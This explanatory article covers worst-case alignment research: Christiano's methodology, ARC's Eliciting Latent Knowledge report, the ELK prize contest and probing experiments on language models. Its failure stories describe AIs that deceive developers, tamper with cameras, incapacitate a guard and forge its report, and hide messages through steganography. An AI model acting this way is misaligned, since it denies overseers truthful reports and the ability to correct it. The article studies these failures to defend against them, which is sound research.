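# Worst-case, algorithm-agnostic formulations of the AI alignment problem

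## What it means to state an alignment problem for any learning algorithm

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Developers make most current systems by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. They give the network examples and use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust the weights a little at a time until its outputs score well. The finished network is called the model. How the model behaves on inputs outside the examples is called its generalisation, and a good score on the examples does not determine it.

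Suppose a developer trains a model to name capital cities, using an error-free answer key written by one person. The model can earn a perfect score by giving the true capital or by giving whatever answer this person would give. These two rules agree on every training question. But the key leaves out Australia, and the person believes its capital is Sydney, so the first rule outputs Canberra and the second outputs Sydney. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about language models in general, that training on an answer key with no mistakes provides no reason to prefer the truth over the questioner's beliefs. Something other than the data determines which rule the model learns, perhaps the size of the network or some quirk of gradient descent.

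A model that outputs Sydney is merely wrong, but another model that fits the answer key could be worse. It could answer truthfully whenever somebody is likely to check, and otherwise answer in whatever way serves some other goal. Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), observed that most techniques for avoiding this depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale. He wanted a technique that would work however those facts turned out.

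### Three things "algorithm-agnostic" can mean

An algorithm-agnostic formulation does not refer to an AI system's architecture or to how developers train it. Researchers develop such formulations in three ways, which lead to quite different guarantees.

The most common formulation is a guarantee over models. The developer may know exactly how training runs, but the method has to work whichever model results. In the capitals example, the network must give true answers even if, without the method, it would have learned to copy the person who wrote the answer key. This is what "worst-case" means here. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses the phrase in an unrelated sense, to mean working to prevent the very worst outcomes.

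Some researchers treat the learner as a black box. They write a procedure that gives data to a learning algorithm and gets a predictor back, without inspecting how the algorithm works. Computer scientists call this a reduction, because it turns one problem into another that a solver already handles. If the learner meets its stated guarantee, the whole procedure works, whether the learner is a neural network or an algorithm nobody has invented yet. But a guarantee of low average error still allows wrong answers to individual questions, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

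A few theorists define an ideal agent instead of a learning algorithm. One example is an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the best action. Theorems about such an agent matter for real systems to the extent that real systems come to resemble it.

Of these, the guarantee over models most needs writing out. Let *A* be a training strategy. Let *w* be a possible world, meaning a full set of facts about how learning works, including which model *M(A, w)* developers get when they use *A*. Let *W* be the set of worlds that are plausible given present knowledge. The goal is to find a strategy for which this holds:

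∃*A* ∀*w* ∈ *W*: *M(A, w)* is not egregiously misaligned, and *A* is competitive in *w*.

Experimental research has the weaker goal of finding a strategy that works in the actual world, about which experiments give evidence. Swapping the quantifiers (∀*w* ∃*A*) also gives a weaker claim, that for any set of facts, some method works. Christiano's stated intuition is that egregious misalignment should be avoidable whatever the empirical facts are. On its face, this supports the swapped version more directly than the one he set out to solve. The two versions are equivalent if developers can run a test that reveals which world they are in, because "run the test, then choose the method" is itself a single strategy. Without such a test, the swapped version remains weaker. For example, if nobody on the project knows the capital of Australia, asking the model for it won't reveal which rule it learned.

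Research also cannot establish everything the formula requires, because nobody can list *W*. Christiano's working criterion is that researchers cannot tell any plausible story in which the strategy fails. One commenter pointed out that such a story might exist even if nobody can tell it. Christiano replied that this difference would matter only once somebody had an algorithm with no known failure story, which he thought was a long way off.

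### Competitiveness

The formula's second clause requires the method to be competitive, because a model that never outputs anything is safe in every world. A method is competitive if it takes only slightly more resources than training the same system without it. Christiano makes this requirement concrete by choosing an unaligned benchmark, an ordinary training method whose abilities the safe method has to match. One of his benchmarks is a machine with cameras and motors. One network learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another network learns to predict the ratings. The machine then searches for plans whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

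How much more expensive an aligned system can be remains an open question. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that it matters a great deal whether the aligned version is 1.01 or 101 times as expensive, and that experiments would have to measure this. He told Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that some colleagues don't share his worry because they think people will accept a somewhat slower or less intelligent system to avoid destroying the world. Those colleagues have an easier technical problem, but they have to be right about how companies and governments behave under pressure.

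### Proposals and failure stories

Christiano alternates between proposing an alignment algorithm and looking for a plausible story about how it fails. He rejects the algorithm if in any such story the result is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.

A failure story for the camera machine is easy to find. Its predictive network may understand the world better than the people rating the videos. Some plans will then involve gaining influence in ways the raters cannot see and using it to tamper with the cameras, so that they show faked footage that looks better than any real future. The planner picks one of those plans. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though he does not claim it is certain. For his purpose, the story only has to be consistent with what he knows.

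Christiano then revises the algorithm by giving the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. That fails too, in a story where the predictive network has worked out facts about things off camera, such as what code a computer is running, through a long search that the assistants cannot repeat. The next proposal, imitative generalisation, searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make the predictions themselves. In Christiano's story against it, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the data straight off the simulation, so nothing rewards it for linking atoms to the things people care about.

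That story turned out to be incoherent, because no computer can run an atom-level simulation of a world that includes the computer. Christiano discarded it, then found that the same difficulty returns if the AI reasons in coarser but still alien concepts, and he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

If a precise algorithm survives the search, researchers should implement and test it. If every algorithm looks doomed, the researcher checks the stories for contradictions, or adds an explicit assumption about the world and discards the stories that violate it. If that fails, the stories may combine into an account of why alignment is impossible in some hard case, which Christiano also counts as a victory. A commenter compared the loop to a standard technique in programming-language research. To solve "there is an *x* that works for every *y*", researchers keep a short list of the *y*'s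 that have caused trouble, find an *x* that works for the whole list, look for a new *y* that breaks it, add that *y* to the list and repeat. Each step then deals with only one quantifier. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* presents the alternation as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker".

This research is less agnostic about the learning algorithm than its universal phrasing suggests. Christiano told Filan that most of the algorithms he considers amount to an objective plus an instruction to minimise it by gradient descent. The failure stories also rely on assumptions about gradient descent, for example that it could find the simplest program that reaches any given score. The research leaves open what the network ends up containing, but it assumes that an optimiser is working on a score.

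### Why the worst case might be easier

A method that has to work in every plausible world is harder to find than a method that has to work in one. *My research methodology* nonetheless gives three reasons why the research itself could go faster:

- Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how the algorithm behaves in practice, so each round is short.
- Since the algorithm has to work in simple and extreme toy cases too, researchers can spend their time on those.
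- An algorithm that survives a very wide range of cases has a good chance of working on future AI, even if nobody knows what that AI will look like or how soon it will come.

One commenter accepted only the last of these. He argued that ruling out every story still requires understanding the algorithm's behaviour, and that solutions that work on toy models tend to break on real ones. Christiano replied that quick rounds and toy cases remain useful as long as algorithms keep failing on them. That seems right, but it mainly justifies the early stages of the work.

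Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that "looks like it works" at 25–50%, and elsewhere in the post at 50%. He says the figure comes largely from a "soup of optimistic intuitions". He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight would come and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel. Part of his optimism is a strong intuition that people who knew what they were doing could avoid egregious misalignment. A critic in the comments objected that egregious misalignment is the default result of strong optimisation, and that nobody can yet write even a sketch of the code that would avoid it. Christiano replied that if unzipping a malicious file makes a computer log its owner's keystrokes, careful programming should have been able to prevent it, whatever the facts about compression, even though such failures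 are in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures. Elsewhere in the comments he said he has no such intuition about bridges, and if asked for one that was safe in the worst case, he would ask why that should be possible.

Christiano's precedent for the method is early cryptography, where researchers began with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and gradually arrived at exact definitions. One such definition is semantic security, which requires that an eavesdropper learn nothing useful from an encrypted message that they couldn't have worked out without it. Christiano concedes that the analogy is loose, because a theorist can fully specify a graph on which an algorithm fails, but no one can fully specify a story about the world. The same history made the researcher Wei Dai more pessimistic about alignment, because cryptographic systems with security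 proofs have failed in practice. Christiano suspected that the proofs had not covered most of these failures and that a theorist could have described the attacks beforehand. Neither worked through an example in their exchange, so it is weak evidence for either view.

### How much paranoia, and what counts as plausible

In the comments on Christiano's post one reader laid out a scale of five attitudes, according to when a researcher is satisfied with an alignment scheme:

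1. Naive: there is a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case: after a hard search for ways it could fail, failure still does not look like the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case: after a hard search, no plausible failure comes to mind.
4. Ordinary paranoia: after a hard search, no logically and physically possible failure comes to mind.
5. Security mindset: in addition, there is a written argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely true.

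The reader described Christiano's position as worst-case. Christiano saw no firm line between that and ordinary paranoia, because he expected the best remaining failure story to become less plausible over time. He regarded security mindset as a stopping point further along the same path, where empirical research would increasingly take over.

The scale depends heavily on the word "plausible". A loose standard turns worst-case work into ordinary paranoia, and a strict one turns it into typical-case work. The Alignment Newsletter's reviewer found the word hard to apply because, he wrote, one failure story is always available: the designers overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a habit that works everywhere else, and when the circumstance arrives something terrible happens. If that story counts, every proposal fails. Christiano agreed that he starts from something of this kind, but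 he then asks why this habit in this circumstance gets people killed, and he adds detail until the story either contradicts something or convinces him. A story is plausible if there is a plausible way to fill in all the details. Nobody can fill in a billion weights, so at some point he stops and uses his judgement. The reviewer replied that he could not reproduce that judgement. This is a weakness in a research method, because two careful people can disagree about whether a proposal fails and have no procedure for settling it.

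### Reasons for assuming the worst

The usual objection to failure stories is that they are far-fetched. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) argues that the right reply to this objection depends on why someone assumed the worst case, and that alignment researchers often conflate the different reasons for doing so.

A process can go wrong because an adversary is at work or because most of its possible results are bad. If ten clever people check the plans of an AI that wants to get something past them, it will probably find the gap they missed, even if harmful plans are rare among all plans. Gradient descent isn't trying to produce a dangerous model, so the risk depends on how common bad models are among those it might find, and showing that one exists proves little. Shlegeris notes that if half of those models were aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving.

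Another reason to assume the worst case is that a solution to it also works in milder cases. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a scheme that is secure under that assumption is also secure when fewer messages are read. A separate consideration is where work helps most. Say the chance of avoiding catastrophe follows an S-shaped logistic curve in the amount of alignment progress. A unit of progress then adds most where the chance is 50%, roughly 25 times what it adds where the chance is 1% or 99%. People who think catastrophe unlikely should therefore work on worlds worse than they expect, and pessimists on worlds better than they expect. Shlegeris also allows for thoroughness as a reason, since a hundred unlikely accidents are together worth some people's time.

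Christiano's program belongs mostly under generality. By Shlegeris's own distinction, "for every plausible model" is a stronger demand than the danger from gradient descent requires, since a dangerous model that training almost never produces adds little risk. The demand makes sense as a way of solving the problem, but a failure story that meets it does not show how likely the failure is.

### Durability and intractability

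Advocates of these formulations claim that a result that doesn't rely on the current way of building AI will still hold if that way changes. This matters in practice if such a change is coming. *Foom & Doom 2* forecasts human-like AI built on learning algorithms that nobody has yet invented, and treats the differences between kinds of machine learning as hugely important for alignment. The forecast strengthens the case for these formulations, but if the differences matter so much, a method that ignores them may also ignore whatever would have made the problem solvable.

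In the comments on Shlegeris's post, a researcher whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions expected most of them to make the alignment problem "entirely impossible", and thought that many assumptions grounded in experiments would hold all the way to human-level AI. Another comment cited the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm does better than any other on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems. The reply was that whether a guarantee is possible depends on what one asks for. Nobody can guarantee good weather forecasts against an adversary who controls the weather, but a forecaster can guarantee to do nearly as well, over a long run, as the best of ten given advisers, whatever the adversary does. The shortfall is called regret. The reply added that it was still to be seen whether "does not deliberately kill anyone" is a modest goal of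 this sort.

Both claims can be checked against particular problems. If these formulations are durable, a statement written for one generation of AI systems should apply to the next without changes. If they are intractable, progress should come only after somebody adds an assumption. An added assumption about the learner can become outdated along with the methods it describes.

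## Eliciting latent knowledge and the builder-breaker game

Later in 2021 Christiano returned to his camera machine in a long report with Mark Xu, also of ARC, and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In this version the machine is the "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and motors that guards a diamond. It is too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI runs it. A network that ARC calls the predictor takes the start of a recording and a plan, and forecasts the rest of the video. As before, the AI picks the plan whose predicted video people rate highest.

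When a plan is too complicated to follow, people can only judge it by the video, which can look the same whether nothing was stolen or a thief left a fake on the pedestal. Extra cameras help until the AI finds a plan that fools all of them. Sending a guard to look has the same weakness. ARC's main worry there is that the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

But the predictor was right about what the camera would show after somebody swapped the diamond, so it must have represented the swap somewhere in its calculations. ARC calls such information latent knowledge, and getting the model to report it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A rater who could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a true answer could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

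The fuller statement of the problem starts with an unaligned benchmark, which consists of an unspecified architecture, loss function (the score that training tries to lower) and optimisation algorithm. A solution must supply a modified architecture and a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The new model must do the original task about as well and as fast, answer questions in ordinary language, and never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

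### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The obvious first attempt is to attach a reporter, an extra set of outputs that shares the predictor's internal calculations, and train it on easy questions. For training data, ARC imagines a weak AI running the vault that sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that the people labeling the videos always see what happened. The hope is that the most natural way to answer is to translate what the predictor has already computed, so the reporter will also answer truthfully about thefts nobody could spot.

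To look for a failure, ARC supposes that the predictor contains a Bayes net, a set of variables called nodes, with arrows and probabilities that specify how each node depends on others. The predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, then works out how likely the values of all the other nodes are, a step called inference. ARC also supposes that the people who label the videos have a Bayes net in their heads, with different nodes. Theirs might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's might have a node for every point in space, giving what is there.

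Two reporters then fit the training data equally well, since both always answer correctly on the easy cases. The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and checks which of the person's values covers that point. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and outputs what a person would conclude from them. After a swap that nobody could detect, the direct translator outputs "No" and the human simulator outputs "Yes".

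This is the Canberra and Sydney problem, except that here the truth is already inside the model. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so gets a better score than the direct translator. ARC mostly sets labelling mistakes aside. It expects to make them rare, for instance by training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people leave doubtful cases unlabelled. It also notes that any method that prefers the direct translator when the labels are perfect will tolerate at least a few errors.

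### The rules of the game

A round of the builder-breaker game goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a way the predictor and the labellers might work, in which the strategy could fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training is meant to find in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead.
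5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, ask for more detail and look for contradictions in it.

If the builder's argument holds up, the breaker has to find another test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker also has to show that the bad answer really is a failure to report knowledge, which takes three things:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved.
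- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question has to concern something concrete, and the case has to be a central one. Running off with the diamond and leaving a fake counts as theft. Swapping its atoms for new carbon atoms one by one over many years is a border case, and the breaker can't use it.
- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while its answer denies that the event happened.

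ARC has no formal definition of "knows" and relies on judgement. The Alignment Newsletter's reviewer found this weakness in Christiano's method generally, but it matters less here. The human simulator gives wrong answers to even the simplest questions, so its failure is clear without a precise definition.

Several readers questioned the word "unambiguously". In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the work, Charlie Steiner objected that whether something is "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world as well as on the diamond. Ramana Kumar saw a contradiction in saying that it is unambiguous whether the diamond is there but ambiguous whether anyone could find out. One author replied that they had no precise definition, but that toy worlds with both properties are easy to build. The report itself gives the example of an AI that represents the world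 as physical fields. Such an AI may have no concept of a chair, yet it should answer "yes" when asked whether this is the chair from a minute ago. If somebody has secretly put an identical chair in its place, the explanation "it looks the same because nothing happened to it" is plainly false, whatever one thinks about the identity of chairs.

### Better training data

If easy questions don't separate the two reporters, the builder next proposes collecting harder ones. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the result herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks for those and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the wrong answer, so training should prefer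 the direct translator.

The breaker responds with a more thorough simulator, a reporter that does the best inference it can with human concepts. A person could understand the operator's trick, so this reporter will check all hundred weaknesses and find number 9. It makes mistakes only where the predictor also missed the trick, and in those cases the direct translator fails too. When the AI later corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no person knows, the thorough simulator outputs that the diamond is safe.

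The builder tries to extend what people know by having AI assistants run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain the results. The operator then uses the new knowledge to invent tricks that nobody could have understood before. ARC assumes that the assistants are honest and do this work as well as their computing budget allows. Amplification and debate, two schemes for supervising such assistants, have their own sections.

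The breaker can still object that there is no reason for gradient descent and science to learn the same things with the same amount of compute. Gradient descent keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anyone understands it, while science changes human knowledge in steps that people can follow. ARC asks readers to compare AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, with a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second might take far more compute to train. A competitive method can't use that much more compute, so the AI may still know things that people and their assistants don't.

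The remaining move on this side is imitative generalisation, Christiano's earlier proposal, which here means searching directly for the best change to the human Bayes net. This ought to close the gap in efficiency. But the best-predicting net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", so people could use it to predict videos without knowing how to find out from it where the diamond is.

ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a model uses to describe the world. ARC doubts that the real mismatch will be as simple as the one between atoms and solid objects, and worries more about models whose internal workings have no short description in human terms. The report calls finding the right correspondence "ontology identification". ARC was very unsure how much of ELK this covers, and thought it could be anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty. Trained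 predictors might also do their own learning or planning internally, which the report leaves for later.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

Both reporters fit the labels, so the builder can compare their internal properties instead. One tool is a regulariser, a penalty that training adds to the loss based on some property of the model, such as its size. The builder wants a property that gives the human simulator a larger penalty than the other reporter.

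**Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator only needs a rule for picking out each human concept among the predictor's variables. Whether this makes the translator simpler depends on the predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that the human model has 1,000 concepts and the simulator takes 100,000 bits to write down. The translator's length is the number of concepts it covers times the length of one rule, so a translator covering all 1,000 is shorter than the simulator only if each rule takes fewer than 100 bits.

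| What the predictor represents | Concepts covered | Bits per rule | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 100,000 | translator |
| Molecules | 1,000 | 400 | 400,000 | 100,000 | simulator |
| Molecules, one question only | 3 | 400 | 1,200 | 100,000 | translator |
| Something stranger, one question only | 3 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | simulator |

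The penalty picks the wrong reporter once a rule takes more than 100 bits. Training a separate reporter for each question raises this limit, because the translator then needs only three concepts while the simulator still needs the whole human model. But the breaker may choose the predictor and nothing caps the length of its rules, so a rule can still exceed the limit. Making the penalty stronger doesn't help either, since with perfect labels the penalty is the only difference between the two reporters' scores. If each labelling mistake reduces the translator's lead by the equivalent of 10 bits, the 70,000-bit lead in the first row allows for 7,000 mistakes.

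ARC checks the argument in a world small enough to write as code, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three rules. The predictor tracks the cells. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of types of object, such as one that "moves diagonally at speed 1". The translator has to store the full cell pattern of every type of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human rules about objects grow more slowly, so if the objects are large enough, the human simulator is shorter than the translator.

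**Computation time.** A human simulator has to reason from the video to its causes for every question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, so penalising slow reporters should help. The breaker responds with a predictor of ten trillion nodes, where even looking up an answer means visiting many of them, and with training questions on which human-style reasoning is fast. ARC found this counterexample less convincing than the earlier ones. A builder could defeat it by finding questions that are slow to answer from the video but quick to answer from the predictor's nodes. Encrypted messages don't qualify, because the predictor can't read them either.

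**Dependence on downstream variables.** The builder penalises reporters according to how much of the predictor's computation they rely on. The predictor calculates the video last, so a reporter that needs the video has to wait for it. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that rips much later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator has to wait for the rip. The breaker replies with a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Before the theft is decided, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so finishes before the translator and answers "safe".

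The builder penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. The translator outputs gibberish if the predictor's nodes change their meaning, whereas the simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by carrying a description of the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever the predictor is different. This adds only as many bits as it takes to describe the predictor, which might be very few if the predictor is built on simple physical laws, even if it contains an enormous number of nodes.

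In a consistency check, the builder compares answers across many situations. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one spot in memory, is really the first step in corrupting the camera. After this action, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really protects the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People, who don't know the trick, think tampering and real protection are equally likely, at 1% each. A simulator explains the safe-looking videos with human beliefs, so it splits them evenly, 25% tampering and 25% real protection. It reports both together only 0.5% of the time, against the 6% expected if they were unrelated. The builder could penalize this pattern, which a translator's answers don't have.

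A bad reporter can respond by adjusting the human answers until the pattern disappears. To know which way to adjust them, it must find out where people are wrong, which could require running the enormous predictor many times. The breaker avoids this problem by supposing that a model only twice the size of the human one already reveals the errors. ARC admitted that the argument was "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still work.

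### The prize contest

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived every counterexample found so far, and a top prize of $50,000 for a promising idea ARC had not considered or one that took a new idea to break. Entrants faced a single test case that combined nine awkward features. For example, the predictor was arbitrarily large but had a short description, and tampering could leave the camera fully disconnected from the world and showing a simulation, so that no later action would reveal anything. An entrant could also win by showing that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other.

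The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, so nobody won the top prize. A proposal won a prize if ARC had to assume something new about the world to break it. Several entries contained tricks that ARC hadn't seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

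The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter for giving answers that help a second AI do some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal values. True answers about the world should help that AI more than answers that reflect a person's mistaken beliefs. ARC credited sixteen people or teams with this idea, more than all the other winning ideas combined. The simple version fails because a reporter can hide information in its choice of words, which is called steganography. The better entries stripped out the wording and checked the answers against each other. To break those entries, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its message in facts that the observations leave open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions would rule out the moon example, but it would not solve the problem when there is tampering, which also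 leaves many facts open.

Another prize went to a proposal that reporters should change their answers only gradually when the world changes gradually. For example, a thief might put up a fake screen faster in each attempt, until it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator reports a theft in each slower attempt and then abruptly reports none, while the translator's answers hardly change. But a predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences, where a small edit such as adding "not" can greatly change the facts described.

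ARC's comments suggest that compression was the hardest idea to break, though ARC did not rank the ideas by how long they lasted. In this approach, another model compresses the predictor's internal state until it can still be used to answer many questions but no longer reveals what the camera saw, so a human simulator has nothing to work from. The counterexample is a compressor that runs the human simulator itself and stores only the conclusions. The simplest version lists every possible world, and ARC was not sure that any computer could do this.

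The report expressed hope for "significant progress" by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at about 50%, and the chance of a major advance within a year at 25%. Judged by the contest, there was no significant progress toward a solution, since ARC found a counterexample even to the ideas that won prizes. It is harder to judge whether there was progress in understanding why the problem is hard. The game was supposed to end with either a strategy ready for testing or a test case that beat every strategy and made ELK look impossible, and the contest produced neither.

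ARC's favourite approach in 2021 was vaguer: look at the reason a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own structure is, while the simulator's are consistent because it searched for a consistent story. Nobody could define "reason" precisely. After the contest, ARC published a paper on an open problem about estimating things without proof, which it called central to its approach to ELK. The later section on mechanistic estimation follows that work. Reviewing the announcement post in hindsight, one reader wrote that, as far as they knew, ELK was still open.

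### Why no architecture appears, and whether Bayes nets can stand in for one

None of these rounds depends on whether the predictor is a transformer, the design behind most language models, or something else. The problem statement takes the architecture as an input. Whenever people produce the labels by looking at observations, predicting what a person would conclude from those observations fits the labels, so the human simulator is always a candidate. The penalties concern length, running time and the order of calculation, which every program has. ARC adds that the problem carries over almost word for word to agents trained by trial and error without a separate predictor.

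The argument does assume gradient descent and access to the model's internal values. The counterexample to AI-assisted science works only if gradient descent can find things out more efficiently than science can. In a footnote, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also predicts that more effective ways of building AI will eventually come, some very different from machine learning, and it leaves the alignment of those systems to future people and AIs. The claim to durability is therefore narrower than the general case for worst-case research suggests. The problem should outlast any particular network design, but the report does not claim that a solution would cover whatever replaces gradient descent.

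The Bayes net is the only specific mechanism in the story, and ARC defends it in two ways. The first is that a predictor could reason with a Bayes net, so a strategy meant for every plausible predictor must work for this one too. This is correct, but a strategy that fails on Bayes nets could still work on every network anyone actually trains.

The second defence is that real, messy predictors should be harder, so starting with the clean case loses nothing. The contest gives this some support. The predictor that stores a list of sentences is not a Bayes net, and it defeats the proposal about gradual answers. It also defeats reporters that may read only a few fixed places in the predictor, because a fact can appear anywhere in the list, whereas a predictor like the Game of Life one keeps each part of the world in a known place.

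Other parts of the test case seem to depend more on bad luck. ARC's list asks for a predictor with a short description, but any good predictor of the vault must also model the people in it, and human psychology has no short description. ARC answers that both reporters account equally well for the human part of the predictor, so that part doesn't help the translator. It adds that the question "isn't completely settled".

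ARC also finds it "weird" that a reporter would fail on a Bayes net if it works on realistic predictors. But the reporter might work on realistic predictors because they happen to store familiar facts in simple places, which the breaker's Bayes net is designed to avoid. ARC accepts that if a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, a simplicity penalty or a patient person looking through the neurons will probably find it. Someone would still have to check that it wasn't the neuron for "people think the diamond is in the room".

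## Easier versions of the latent-knowledge problem tested on language models

Experiments on latent knowledge address a narrower problem than the builder-breaker game does. ARC wanted a training strategy that yields a truthful reporter for every predictor that training might plausibly produce. An experimenter instead takes one language model, applies a method for extracting what it knows, and counts how often the method is right on questions with known answers.

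A high score is evidence about the model tested, but doesn't guarantee that the method will work on any other model. Scoring also requires someone who can check the answers, whereas the SmartVault problem is about thefts that nobody can detect. Researchers partly get around this by withholding known answers from the method, for example by training it only on easy questions and testing it on hard ones.

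The full guarantee may be impossible to keep. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between "robustly capable" agents cannot be certain to produce an honest one, even when every training answer is graded correctly. The proof assumes that each question refers unambiguously to something in a language that the agent and its developers share, so the difficulty remains even without an ontology mismatch. A method that works must therefore rely on some tendency in training that favours honest agents, and experiments can test whether real training has one.

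### Searching for truth without labels

The human simulator fits the training data because people write the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses only a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. It takes a question such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the word "Yes" or "No" doesn't itself give the two versions away. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as its input, then gives the probability that each version is true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity small, averaged over many questions:

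(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to both, which would add 0.25 to the loss.

The team tested contrast-consistent search on six models and ten sets of questions, using the true answers only to score it. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the true answers. The method sorts answers into two groups without identifying which is true, so the researchers used the assignment that scored higher.

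They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to see whether a model would imitate the mistakes. Most did not, but UnifiedQA did. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a model's activations can contain the right answer when its output is wrong.

But the formula doesn't single out the truth. The true answer to the Canberra question is p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, while the person who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia would answer p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. The formula gives exactly zero for both. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that however one sorts the questions into two groups, some probe reproduces that sorting and gets the best possible score, so a human simulator can get that score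 too.

The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. The team tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews and using probes to detect whether each review was positive. The probes' accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave her wrong answers, while other label-free methods mostly gave the right ones.

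Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the simpler Alice experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. They still expect stricter consistency checks to fail, because a capable model will represent the beliefs of many people, and those beliefs are consistent too.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Labels may therefore be necessary, at least for easy questions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how useful such labels are. They fine-tuned (further trained) eight models on each of 12 datasets. Each resulting model answers correctly if the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake if the name is "Bob". In one dataset, for example, the model accepts a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit is one too high. The hidden knowledge is the correct answer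 to Bob's prompts, which the datasets include.

The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe scored 0.79. A probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the increase in difficulty, it recovered 89%. Contrast-consistent search, trained on all the questions as its inventors intended, recovered 15%.

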